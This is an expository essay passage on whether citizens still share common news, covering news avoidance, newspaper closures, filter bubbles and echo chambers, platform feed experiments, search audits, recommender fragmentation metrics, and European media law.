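The most recent figures cover more countries but are self-reported. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) describes a survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets.

| | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users, who typically get news once a week and have little or no interest in it | 16% (2021) | 25% |
| "News lovers", the most frequent and interested users | 29% (2021) | 22% |
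| Extremely or very interested in news | 59% (2021) | just under 46% |
| Sometimes or often avoid news | 29% (2017) | 42% |
| Get news only from social media and video networks | 6% (2020) | 12% |

The first row gives the best estimate of how many people now hardly follow the news, which is a quarter. Pew Research Center surveys in the United States found a surprisingly similar share. In 2025, 18% of adults said they followed the news only now and then and 7% hardly ever, a total of 25%, up from 17% in 2016.

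The 42% who avoid news is a less useful figure, because someone can avoid the news on a bad day and read three papers on a good one. In Norway, avoidance rose by nine points in a year when the media extensively covered the crisis over Greenland and two scandals around the crown princess. The Reuters Institute thinks that coverage probably contributed. Norwegians who were tired of reading about the crown princess still knew what the main story was, so avoidance there may have been a sign of a shared agenda.

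Young people are different because many never had the habit. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 56% of those who had not read a newspaper in the past week had never read one regularly, and 21% of those who had not watched television news had never watched it regularly. Jim Egan, the report's author, told the German broadcaster DW that most young people are "not even starting" to follow the news.

Choice lets people leave the news audience, but it can't fully explain why they leave. In 2021 people already had more to watch than they could get through in a lifetime, yet interest in news has dropped by 13 points since then. Part of the drop may only be a return to normal after the pandemic, when people relied on the news to find out whether they could leave the house.

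### When the local paper closes

When a newspaper closes, its readers lose it without choosing to, although the choices of other people and advertisers may have caused the closure. Zuckerman (2026), in *Civic Information Architecture*, reports that more than 400 American dailies closed between 2005 and 2023, leaving just over a thousand. He cites a 2019 Duke University study in which newspapers produced nearly 60% of original local stories. Residents who never bought the paper may therefore also lose the facts that their local radio station took from it.

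Darr, Hitt and Dunaway (2018), in *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior*, tested whether closures affect split-ticket voting, in which someone backs one party for president and the other for the Senate. In The Conversation's *When newspapers close, voters become more partisan*, they describe finding 110 closures between 2009 and 2012, mostly of weeklies, and comparing the 2012 results in those counties with results in statistically similar counties that had kept their papers. Split-ticket voting was about 1.9% lower where a paper had closed.

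The counties that lost papers may already have been in decline, and that decline may have made people vote by party. To check, the researchers ran the same comparison for counties whose papers closed in 2013 and 2014, after the election, and reported in Scientific American that they found no difference. That makes it more likely that the closures themselves had an effect, though a local slump that began in 2010 could still have caused both an early closure and a change in voting.

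The researchers also tried to find out why. If voters had become less informed about local politics, more of them should have left the lower offices on the ballot blank. According to ExpertClick's *Newspaper Closures Drive Partisan Identity*, this did not happen. The researchers think people switched to national news and used its party labels to judge candidates closer to home. Counting common texts would miss this harm, because residents may have lost one they shared with their neighbours but gained several they shared with the whole country.

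The harm is also small. The researchers point out that margins of less than 1.9% decided three races for the House of Representatives in 2018, but a fall in ticket-splitting changes a result only if most of the voters who stop splitting choose the same party. And a person may have good reasons to vote for one party throughout.

Their next study came closer to separating the effect of sharing a text from the effect of its content. In July 2019 the *Desert Sun*, a daily in Palm Springs, California, dropped national politics from its opinion page for a month and filled the space with local writers and subjects. For *Home Style Opinion* (2021), Darr, Hitt and Dunaway surveyed people there before and after, and did the same around Ventura, where a similar paper, the *Ventura County Star*, had changed nothing. By the end of the month, politically engaged people around Palm Springs felt less distant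 from the other party than comparable people around Ventura did.

Palm Springs had a common newspaper before, during and after July, so if the newspaper caused the change, it did so through its contents. The study compared only two towns, so any local event that month could have produced some of the difference. It also doesn't show whether the effect lasted. It found the effect among people who were already engaged, and residents who never read the opinion page had no reason to notice that its contents had changed.

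### Leaving the news or reading different news

Two strangers can be less likely to follow the same news in a country with one channel than in a country with two, if fewer people follow the news. In a hypothetical country where 80% of people follow the news, split equally between two channels with nothing in common, two strangers follow the same channel 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 for each channel, added together). In a second country with only one channel, where half the people have stopped following the news, the figure is 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

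Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 15% of Americans watch at least eight hours of partisan television news a month, most of them mainly on one channel. That is a much larger share than the roughly 5% in online echo chambers, so the online evidence alone is less reassuring than it may seem. It is still much smaller than the 53% of television viewers who watch almost no news.

Giving up the news has probably done more than choosing partisan news to reduce what people share. It is much harder to say whether it has also done more harm. A viewer of partisan news may learn to despise the other side, while someone who watches cookery programmes instead only misses the latest news about them, and may be a better neighbour as a result. Lippmann would not have been very worried by people giving up the news, as long as the public could still be roused in a crisis.

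But people who leave affect the news that remains. Yang and González-Bailón point out that editors and ranking software use clicks and viewing time to gauge what the public wants, so if a committed minority supplies most of the clicks, its tastes are treated as everyone's. Prior's argument about voters is similar. The electorate has become more partisan although the cookery fan has not, and the front page she no longer reads may have too. Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect, and Yang and González-Bailón had no data on whether their heavy news users were politically active in other ways.

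## 2011 to 2026: Feeds chosen by algorithms

Editors can use clicks to judge what a whole audience wants, and ranking software can use them to judge what each person wants. In *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser (2011) argued that this personalisation was destroying the shared facts on which democracy relies. He had helped to run MoveOn, an American campaign group with millions of members, and had expected the internet to bring citizens together.

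Pariser dates the change to 4 December 2009, when Google announced that it would personalise search for everyone, using 57 signals such as location, browser and earlier searches. In the spring of 2010, during the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, he asked two friends to search for "BP". Both were educated, white, left-leaning women in the north-eastern United States, but one saw news and the other saw investment information. He also noticed that his conservative friends had disappeared from his main Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from progressive friends.

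Pariser calls the information that personalisation software selects for each person a filter bubble. He says that, unlike the audience of a partisan newspaper or a golf channel, each person is alone in their bubble, cannot see it and did not choose to enter it. The claim about being alone is too strong. Two people's bubbles can differ overall and still contain many of the same items, just as no two private libraries are identical although thousands of them include the Bible. The software also predicts what someone will like partly from what similar people liked, which pushes similar people towards the same things.

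The invisibility of personalisation matters more to the dispute about common texts. In a later interview with The Markup, Pariser said people had always lived in their own information universes to some extent, but could once see roughly how far theirs was from the average. A reader of a fringe magazine saw the big newspapers on the same rack, but a feed gives its user no such comparison. Because neighbours cannot tell what is in each other's feeds, personalisation can remove common knowledge even when people still read much the same things.

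### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Nguyen (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that people who worry about bubbles often confuse epistemic bubbles with echo chambers. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, sometimes by accident. A man who gets all his news from friends who are professors of aesthetics will hear about every new opera but may miss that his country is sliding into fascism, even if each friend is honest and well informed. Pariser's filter bubbles are epistemic bubbles that software creates.

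A bubble can also make people too confident. Someone who picks his advisers because they favour the Paleo diet learns nothing about the diet from their agreement. Nguyen, borrowing from Wittgenstein, compares relying on such agreement to checking a headline by looking at more copies of the same newspaper. The warning applies as much to common texts as to feeds, because 101 voters who all follow one article do no better than a single voter.

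An echo chamber, in Nguyen's sense, is a community whose members have learned to distrust everyone outside it, though they may hear outsiders quite often. He draws on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the mainstream media and gave his listeners explanations for what opponents said. Regular listeners therefore already had a reason to dismiss a critical newspaper article. Showing people what they have missed can burst a filter bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. Weydner-Volkmann (2022), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers and Shared Experience*, stresses Nguyen's suggestion that people can escape an echo chamber if they come to trust somebody outside it.

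Limbaugh's programme was itself a common text, because millions of people heard it in the same form. So an echo chamber does not need personalisation, and a common text can hold one together. A text that both camps read may not help either, because people who distrust its author will take it as further evidence against him. For example, the resident who thinks the council invented its estimate for the swimming pool has read the same front page as her neighbour.

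Weydner-Volkmann connects both problems to Dewey's idea that a public learns by experience. People first notice a problem that affects them all, then discuss solutions, then judge how the chosen one worked. On this account, a bubble interferes with the first step, because some of the people affected never hear of the problem. An echo chamber interferes mainly with the second step, because its members discount what outsiders say. Common reading could help with the first step much more than with the second.

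### Habermas on a public of authors

Habermas returned to the theory of the public sphere in a German essay in 2021 and a short book in 2022, which came out in English the following year. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) argues that platforms such as Facebook and Twitter are new because they work without editors. A broadcaster has a known staff who answer for the programme and an anonymous audience that receives it, whereas a platform gives its users what he calls blank slates, on which any of them can address all the others.

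He compares this with printing, which made everybody a potential reader, although people took a very long time to learn to read. Digital media now make everybody a potential author, and authors also have to learn their role, which includes noticing what they do not know. He thinks that until they do, networks will spread without limit while closing into circles that shut out one another's objections.

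This is a change from Habermas's earlier theory. In 1962 he complained that broadcasting kept its listeners from talking back, and he adopted C. Wright Mills's condition that nearly as many people should express opinions as receive them. Platforms come closer to meeting that condition than newspapers did. Habermas now emphasises that somebody must also select and check what people say, and he blames the lack of such checks for much of the damage.

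He also thinks that social media blur the line between public and private. People writing to a friend could gossip, exaggerate and expect sympathy, while those writing for print had to choose a subject that mattered to strangers and meet an editor's standards. People now write to strangers online as they would to a friend, and the strangers respond with likes. Habermas calls the result a new, intimate kind of public sphere, neither public nor private by the old standards. Its users welcome voices that agree with them and reject those that do not. They may eventually see the national debate as just another circle, with its own prejudices and no more deserving of their attention.

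He contrasts these groups with movements that form counterpublics. The feminists in Fraser's example wanted to put domestic violence on the general agenda, so they assumed that one existed. A group that regards the wider debate as a fraud does not aim to put issues on its agenda.

### Why citizens need the same topics

Habermas argues from his theory of democracy that citizens need a shared sense of what is relevant. He says a public sphere should direct every citizen's attention to the same topics, so that each can form a judgement about matters that need a decision.

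Parliaments make laws that bind everybody, and most citizens influence those laws only by voting. Each person votes alone, so any common reasoning has to happen beforehand, in public. Suppose half the town votes in a council election on whether to close the swimming pool, while the other half votes on a rumour about the mayor. Neither the winner nor the voters can tell what the town decided about the pool. Habermas adds that citizens must be able to see their disagreement as having consequences and as a dispute over better reasons. Swimmers who lose the vote have some reason to accept the result if the other side heard and answered their case, but it will look arbitrary if the other side never knew they had one.

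He also thinks the press maintains a picture of the world that nearly everyone assumes nearly everyone else accepts. Such a picture is close to common knowledge. This is why he worries about how people perceive the public sphere as well as what they read, since people who believe others no longer listen have little reason to address them.

These reasons require citizens to have topics in common, reliable information about them and some confidence that other people are paying attention, but not to read the same article. Habermas observes that television still takes its main subjects and positions from the few serious newspapers left, so a text that few people read can help set an agenda for many.

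Habermas's evidence covers the media more than their users. In Germany, the reach of printed newspapers and magazines fell from 60% in 2005 to 22% in 2020, and among people aged 14 to 29 it fell from 40% to 6%. But in a survey across the European Union in late 2019, 77% of people named television as a main source of national political news, and 20% named social media. Habermas concludes that television and radio still gave at least three-quarters of the electorate reliable and varied information. He says that the data to test his hypothesis about changed perceptions do not exist. In the Reuters Institute's survey for 2026, 12% of people got news only from social media and video networks. This gives a rough idea of how large the group he had in mind could be, but not of how its members see the wider public.

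### What his critics dispute

Pfetsch (2024) objects in *The Decline of Deliberative Democracy in the Age of Digital Capitalism* that societies had many discordant publics before platforms existed, and that the mass media hardly integrated them. She thinks Habermas still wants the old gatekeepers back. Other critics add that he is too kind to the gatekeepers, who often manipulated opinion, and too harsh on platforms, where people the press ignored have found one another. They also point out that private and public life have overlapped in every society.

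Habermas's claim that platforms do not select content is weak, because platforms ban users, remove posts and decide the order of everything that remains. He partly concedes this when he later calls it naive to describe companies that steer communication by algorithm as neutral networks. This changes the problem he raises but does not make it smaller, because a platform can make a separate selection for each reader, while an editor gives all readers the same one.

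Patberg, in *Digital Fragmentation*, accepts more of the diagnosis but complains that Habermas's essay leaves readers "at a loss as to where we should go from here". He argues that people need to decide what social media should do in a democracy before they can say how to redesign them. People use them to pass on facts, organise protests and debate, and a design that suits one purpose may not suit another. Patberg also finds the essay oddly disconnected from Habermas's own work on democracy beyond the nation state, even though the platforms operate across borders.

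These objections apply to Habermas's history and his lack of a remedy. They do less to weaken his argument about voting, because an electorate has to consider the same questions even if newspapers always chose those questions badly. The best-known evidence on whether algorithms stop voters from considering the same questions comes from experiments that changed people's feeds.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

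Before the American presidential election of 2020, university researchers agreed with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to alter volunteers' feeds for three months. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and their colleagues published the results in 2023. Each experiment compared people with altered feeds to people whose feeds stayed the same.

| Change to the feed | People in the study | What happened to the feed |
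|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, with no ranking by algorithm | 23,391 on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram | More political posts and more from untrustworthy sources; on Facebook, less uncivil language and more from politically mixed sources |
| No reshared posts | 23,402 on Facebook | Much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources |
| About a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | More posts from the other side and less uncivil language |

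None of the changes measurably affected how far apart people were on political issues or how much they disliked the other party. The newest-first feed made people spend much less time on both platforms. According to *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), users engaged more with news under the algorithm than under the newest-first feed. So the algorithm did not simply hide news, even though the newest-first feed contained more politics.

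In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues questioned the comparison. Around the election, Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to hold back false and inflammatory posts. Bagchi and colleagues found that these changes had cut the share of news from untrustworthy sources in users' feeds by at least 24%. For part of the time, the experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. This weakens the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy material, and leaves open whether switching from the ordinary algorithm would have changed their attitudes. Guess and his colleagues had warned that their results could differ in other circumstances, but newspapers had mostly reported the results as a general finding about Facebook's algorithm.

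The feed that the volunteers left in 2020 no longer exists, because Facebook has changed its ranking again. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that these changes made news less visible.

### Two experiments on X

In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues altered feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without needing the platform's permission. They gave 1,256 users a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved these posts down for some participants and showed more of them to others. People who saw fewer became about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more became colder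 by about the same amount. The researchers estimated that this equalled about three years of change in Americans' attitudes, though they did not show that the effect would last.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues), published in *Nature* in February 2026, reports a 2023 experiment on the platform's own ranking. The experiment involved 4,965 active users in the United States, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. The researchers randomly assigned them to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for seven weeks, and could compare people who switched feeds with people who did not.

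People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative opinions on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. People who switched away from it hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and its users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the algorithm was turned off.

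This offers one explanation for the 2020 results. The Facebook and Instagram volunteers had mostly used an algorithmic feed for years, so switching it off may have come too late to undo its influence. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta's algorithm in 2020 and X's in 2023 promoted different things. Party loyalty did not change in the X experiment either. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that views on current issues can change within weeks but deeper identities may take much longer.

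### Hostility and shared reading

Most of these findings concern polarisation, meaning whether a feed makes people dislike their opponents or move further from them in their views. But the case for common texts depends on whether two people have seen the same thing and each can count on the other having seen it. A feed can change how people feel about one another without changing how much they have seen in common.

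A newest-first feed is also a poor baseline for judging how much an algorithm reduces common reading. Two people who follow the same hundred accounts will see different posts if one looks at breakfast and the other at supper, whereas an algorithm that ranked posts by overall popularity would show them both the same ones. An algorithm that ranks posts by each user's habits could produce more overlap than a newest-first feed or less, and researchers could find out which by comparing pairs of users' feeds.

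Changing the feeds of some volunteers also cannot change a national conversation. The volunteers' friends, and the journalists and politicians everyone was discussing, went on using Facebook as before. If algorithms do most of their damage by breaking up the shared agenda, both groups in the experiment would have been harmed equally.

People whose feeds had no reshared posts knew less about recent news than other participants. Resharing is how one post reaches millions of people in the same form, so this is modest evidence that a platform can spread shared facts as well as divide people. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues, however, used data on 208 million American Facebook users to compare the political news that liberals and conservatives saw in 2020. The two audiences were further apart in what the feed displayed than in everything their friends, pages and groups had posted, and further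 apart again in what they clicked on. Some news sources had an almost entirely conservative audience. The study measures overlap directly, but only between two camps, and two liberals may also have seen nothing in common.

In the X experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, people who moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to put first the issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. An algorithm can therefore change people's priorities within seven weeks, but this does not show that their priorities grew further apart. If the share of a group putting such issues first rose from 50% to 54.7%, the chance that two members agreed on which kind of issue came first would barely change, from 50% to 50.4%.

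The algorithm also demoted posts by traditional media. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* describes a smaller test on X in late 2023, in which 243 users spent a week with each kind of feed. The algorithmic feed contained less news, but that news was less extreme, less partisan and slightly more reliable. Both studies suggest that X's ranking may have reduced what people have in common much as cable television did, by giving them less news.

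### Search results

Pariser's comparison of his two friends could not show that Google had personalised their results. A search engine can give the same person different results for the same search within a minute, because it runs tests and its computers are not perfectly synchronised. In 2013 Anikó Hannák, Christo Wilson and colleagues ran identical control searches alongside those of 200 real users to allow for this. After subtracting the differences between the controls, they found that about 12% of results differed because of personalisation. Most of the personalisation they could trace came from the user's location and from being logged in to a Google account.

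A larger audit covered the German election campaign of 2017. More than 4,000 people installed software that ran the same searches on their computers and sent the results to Tobias Krafft, Katharina Zweig and colleagues. In searches for a politician's name, fewer than two results in ten, on average, could have been personalised. For a party's name the figure was at most four in ten, and local branches accounted for part of that. Neither audit supports Pariser's claim that there is no standard Google any more.

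In 2023 Ronald Robertson and colleagues reported that Americans using Google during the 2018 and 2020 elections chose more partisan and less reliable news than the search results had offered them. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) describes a similar gap on a mobile news app, where the recommended articles were more varied than the ones users opened. Part of such a gap arises because people open only a few of the items they see, but a mismatch remained after the study adjusted for that. Pariser's distinction between filters that people choose and filters that come to them is harder to maintain when the software offers a wider range of news than people open.

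The search audits are limited evidence about shared reading because they only compare what people see when they type the same words. Uniform results help people who already share an agenda, but they do little to create one. Two residents who both search for the swimming pool will probably get the same first page of results, but a resident who never hears of the closure won't know to search for it.

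### Studies that measure the shared agenda

Few researchers have measured directly whether users of personalised news still agree on which issues matter. For *Shrinking core*, Moeller and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,556 people in 2016. Those who used personalised news had not narrowed their attention to a few heavily discussed topics, and they were more interested than other people in less discussed ones. The researchers attributed this interest to age and education, because younger and better educated people both liked such topics and used more personalised news. A single survey cannot show whether personalisation strengthened that interest, but this one gave no sign that it was shrinking the set of issues people had in common.

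For *Common Core in Danger*, Magin and colleagues asked 356 Germans to keep a diary for two weeks in 2016. Every day the participants named the two most important political issues and where they had learned about them. The researchers worked out each person's "issue horizon", which combined the variety of issues, the attention to the leading one and the overlap with other people's issues. Relying on social media made people's horizons neither more nor less compatible. Among people with extreme political views, those who relied on news media had horizons closer to everyone else's.

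This study comes closest to testing Habermas's worry, and it supports him only in part. It found that social media did no general damage, but that people at the political extremes who did not follow journalism were at risk of losing touch with everyone else. The study is small and ten years old, and it took place in a country where the arrival of refugees dominated politics. The people at the extremes who read newspapers may also already have been in touch with everyone else. Choi's findings in South Korea are also a concern, because people whose interests had become specialised were less likely to return to general ones.

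The most direct recent measurement comes from an experiment the Washington Post ran before launching an AI search tool. It took place from 1 October to 7 November 2024 and included 37,561 readers who used the search box on the newspaper's site. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that one group got the usual list of articles, while the other also got a short AI answer above it, with links to up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive. The researchers sorted the articles into topics and defined the shared core as the quarter of topics that had reached the most readers in the group without AI answers.

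Readers with AI answers took in 69% more information about the core topics. The share who saw any of it rose from 37% to 55%, so the chance that two random readers had both seen some rose from about 14% to 31%. Pairs of readers also had more similar topics overall. But they also spread their attention more widely, and the ten most popular topics fell from 41% to 37% of everything the group took in. Both happened because total information per reader rose by 82%, more than the 69% rise for the core topics, which made the core topics' share of the total about 7% smaller.

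The result counts against Sunstein's assumption that wider choice must leave people with less in common, since here variety and overlap grew together. But the experiment included only people who had searched a newspaper's website, which leaves out those who have given up news. It also varied only whether readers got an AI answer, not how personalised that answer was.

Lee and colleagues also counted an answer as consumed if it appeared on the screen, whether or not anybody read it. If they had counted only the articles people opened, the core topics would have reached 35% of readers with AI answers and 37% of those without, so the gain depends on people having read the answers. They inferred the topic of each answer from the articles it cited and did not analyse its wording, so their figures measure whether readers saw the same topics. Two readers who asked about the election in different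 words could count as sharing the topic without having read any of the same sentences.

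## 2018 to 2026: Laws and designs meant to keep some reading shared

A news app can combine shared and personalised news, for example by giving three of its ten places to stories that everybody sees and letting software fill the other seven. Readers give up only a little choice, but they may also gain less in common than the designers hope. If each reader opens each common story with a probability of 40%, independently of other stories and readers, the chance that two readers have both opened at least one of the three is 41% (1 − 0.84³). Six common stories would raise the chance to 65% but leave the software only four places. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what citizens need the news for.

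### Four theories of a good recommender

In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) argues that people must say which theory of democracy they hold before they can call a recommender good or bad for democracy. She discusses liberal, participatory and deliberative theories, and briefly sketches a critical one.

In liberal theories, citizens need to know the main issues during a campaign and to hear of a crisis when one breaks out. Otherwise they may read what they please, even if that is mostly cat videos and celebrity news, as long as the choice is really theirs. A liberal recommender therefore follows each reader's interests, lets readers change its settings, and might let them read without handing over their data. Helberger adds that some filter bubbles could be "expertise bubbles", in which people who know a lot about a subject learn more. That would help a democracy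 that relies heavily on experts to define issues. On this theory, the dangers are software that misreads or manipulates people's preferences, and companies that gain power over opinion because they hold the data.

Participatory theories hold that citizens should take part in politics all year round, so editors have to draw attention to things people ought to know. If a reader spends her evenings on celebrity news, the recommender might nudge her towards some politics. But it should also fit the style and difficulty of articles to her, because a text that engages one group may put off another. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) condenses this into a rule that users should see the same topics, which would give them a shared agenda, but need not see the same articles.

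In a deliberative theory, readers should see good arguments against their own opinions, made calmly and with equal space for each side. This requires more personalisation in one respect, because software has to know what a reader believes before it can find something that challenges her. Two neighbours who disagree about closing the swimming pool might then receive opposite articles about it, much as Mill's two camps traded pamphlets. Helberger thinks that public service media could build such a recommender, but that social media platforms probably won't.

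A critical recommender would prominently feature marginalised people and unpopular opinions, including those expressed in angry or provocative language that a deliberative editor might cut. Helberger also notes that a bubble can help such groups find the courage to speak, which was Fraser's reason for valuing counterpublics.

None of these theories requires everybody to read the same article. Helberger mentions one arrangement that would come close, in which a newspaper keeps a varied front page and uses software only to suggest background and further reading. Readers can skip the front page, so this barely limits their choice, but it also does little to guarantee common reading.

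Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for democratic recommenders, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues let each media company choose the theory of democracy that fits its mission. That is sensible advice for a company but not for a country, because if Habermas is right that voters must consider the same questions, every newspaper could defensibly choose the liberal model and the country could still lose its shared agenda. A state that imposed the deliberative model on all of them would override the many citizens who hold a liberal theory. The list of theories may also be too short. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticises writers on the subject for neglecting agonism, the view that political conflict never ends and that a democracy should make it productive.

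### Measuring what different users see

Vrijenhoek and colleagues turned the four theories into five measures that a newsroom can calculate. Fragmentation, the measure that bears on common reading, compares the recommendations that two users receive and averages the result over many pairs. Software first groups all the articles about one event, so the measure compares stories rather than articles. A score of 0 means two users' recommendations match completely, and 1 means they have nothing in common. A liberal recommender should have a high score, and a participatory or deliberative one a low score.

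The first version of the measure used a formula for comparing ranked lists. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Suppose Anna's app shows her stories 1 and 2, Ben's shows him stories 2 and 3, and each reader divides their attention equally between their two stories. Somebody tosses a coin to choose Anna or Ben, picks a story at random from that person's list, and asks you whose list it came from. If it is story 1 or 3, you can tell, and you have learned one bit, the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If it is story 2, you learn nothing, because it is equally likely to have come from either list. Story 2 comes up half the time, so you learn 0.5 bits on average, which is the divergence between the two lists.

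The formula gives the same answer. Write *A* for Anna's distribution over the three stories (½, ½, 0), *B* for Ben's (0, ½, ½) and *M* for their average (¼, ½, ¼). Then

D(*A*, *B*) = H(*M*) − ½H(*A*) − ½H(*B*), where H(*P*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution's outcome is. It is 1.5 bits for *M* and 1 bit each for *A* and *B*, so D is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. D would be 0 if the lists were identical, because you could never tell from the story whose list it came from, and 1 if they had no story in common, because you always could.

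Vrijenhoek and colleagues make two adjustments. They take the square root, which behaves like an ordinary distance and turns 0.5 into about 0.71. They also give more weight to stories near the top of a list, since people often don't scroll down. The first story has a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, so in a list of two stories the first gets two-thirds of the total weight. Anna and Ben still share one story out of two, but their score now depends on where it appears.

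| Position of the shared story | Divergence in bits | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring position | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| First for both | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Second for Anna, first for Ben | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Second for both | 0.67 | 0.82 |

They tried the measure on records of what users of Microsoft's news site had seen and clicked on in the autumn of 2019. Six ways of ranking the stories scored between 0.88 and 0.94. For comparison, two readers would score about 0.90 if the same stories in the same places made up a fifth of the weight in each list and the lists had nothing else in common. A ranking by popularity scored 0.89, about the same as the personalised ones, although a list of the most popular stories should be much the same for everyone. This is probably because each method could only reorder the stories that the site had already offered a particular user, and many of those stories had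 one click or none. The scores may therefore reflect the site's original selection more than the methods under test.

The result also depends on the software that groups articles into stories. If it failed to group Anna's and Ben's articles about the pool closure, it would count them as two stories and overstate fragmentation. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023) focuses on this step. Even a perfect score of 0 would not show that users had read any of the articles, or that they had a common text, since they might have seen different articles about the same events.

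### What European law requires

European legislators have so far regulated users' control over recommenders but have not limited fragmentation. Article 38 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its single sentence, reprinted in *Prighter's Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires them to offer at least one version of each of their recommender systems that is "not based on profiling". European data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour.

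Users have to choose this version themselves. According to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems*, Christel Schaldemose, who led the negotiations for the European Parliament, wanted personalisation to be off by default, but the proposal failed. The weaker rule that passed has led to lawsuits. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to the profiled feed after they had chosen the unprofiled one. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to cancel its designation as a very large platform, or at least to lift the duty to offer an unprofiled version. It lost in November 2025.

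The effect on common reading depends on what a platform offers in place of personalised recommendations. TikTok announced in 2023 that Europeans who turned personalisation off would see videos popular where they lived and around the world, so two neighbours who did this would probably see many of the same ones. Facebook offered a feed of posts from friends and followed pages, newest first, which differs from person to person. Both options give users the control that the article was meant to secure, so any gain in common texts is accidental.

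Other parts of the Act could do more. According to a post on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website about constitutional law, Article 27 requires all online platforms to tell users how their recommenders work, and Articles 34 and 35 require the largest ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those from the design of recommenders. Harm to civic discourse is one of these risks under the Act. A regulator who accepted Habermas's argument might ask a platform to show that its users still come across the same main issues. The fragmentation measure could provide the figures, but somebody would have to decide how much fragmentation is too much, and the answer would depend on which of Helberger's theories they used.

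The European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) deals with both sides of the dispute in separate articles. Under Article 3, which has applied since 8 November 2024, governments must respect people's right to a plurality of editorially independent media and maintain the conditions for it. This concerns what media are available, so a country with twenty independent outlets would comply even if no two neighbours ever used the same one.

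Article 20, which applies from 8 May 2027, gives users a right to change the settings of any device or interface that controls their access to programmes, such as a television's home screen. Manufacturers must make this easy to do at any time. This favours individual choice, but the article leaves in place national rules under an older directive, which allows governments to require "appropriate prominence" for services of general interest. A government may therefore still require a good place on the screen for public channels. Commercial channels lose that position, and viewers may have to scroll past public channels they never watch, though they remain free to ignore them.

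### Public broadcasters and everyone's own schedule

Public broadcasters have a duty to serve the whole population, usually called universality. This can mean that everybody finds something for them, or that everybody can take part in the same thing. Broadcasters could once ignore the difference, because a channel with one schedule tried to do both. A recommender helps with the first, by showing opera to one person and wrestling to another, but may undermine the second. The BBC's charter includes both meanings, requiring the corporation to serve all audiences and to "bring people together for shared experiences". The second requirement amounts to a duty to supply solidarity goods.

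Broadcasters mostly mix personalised recommendations with editors' choices. iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, shows signed-in viewers programmes recommended for them alongside others picked by editors. At Sveriges Radio, the Swedish public broadcaster, journalists rate each news item for its importance, how long it will stay relevant and qualities such as original reporting. Software then ranks the items by these ratings, so the order reflects editors' judgements about the news instead of predictions about a listener. Listeners who want something closer to a Daily Me have to look elsewhere, and editors keep the power that Chander and Volokh complained about.

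Independence matters more where editors keep that power. Article 5 of the Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires governments to ensure that public service media are independent, impartially offer a variety of information and opinions, and have adequate and predictable funding. It lets each country define its broadcasters' remit, so it does not itself require universality.

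The burden on people who don't want the common programmes is plainest in funding. A British household that watches live television on any channel must pay for a licence, even if no one in it likes the BBC. American taxpayers now pay much less. In July 2025 Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had promised to public broadcasting, and Zuckerman thinks the loss leaves some of the country's poorest communities even less able to follow local politics. He is more hopeful about experiments with online public spaces that local communities control.

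### One book for a whole city

In 1998 Nancy Pearl, a librarian at the Seattle Public Library, invited the whole city to read *The Sweet Hereafter*, Russell Banks's novel about a town after a school bus accident. The library held discussions and Banks came to speak. Chicago followed in 2001 with Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and gave out lapel pins so that readers could recognise one another. Hundreds of other places have since run similar programmes, many of them paid for from 2006 by the National Endowment for the Arts, a federal agency.

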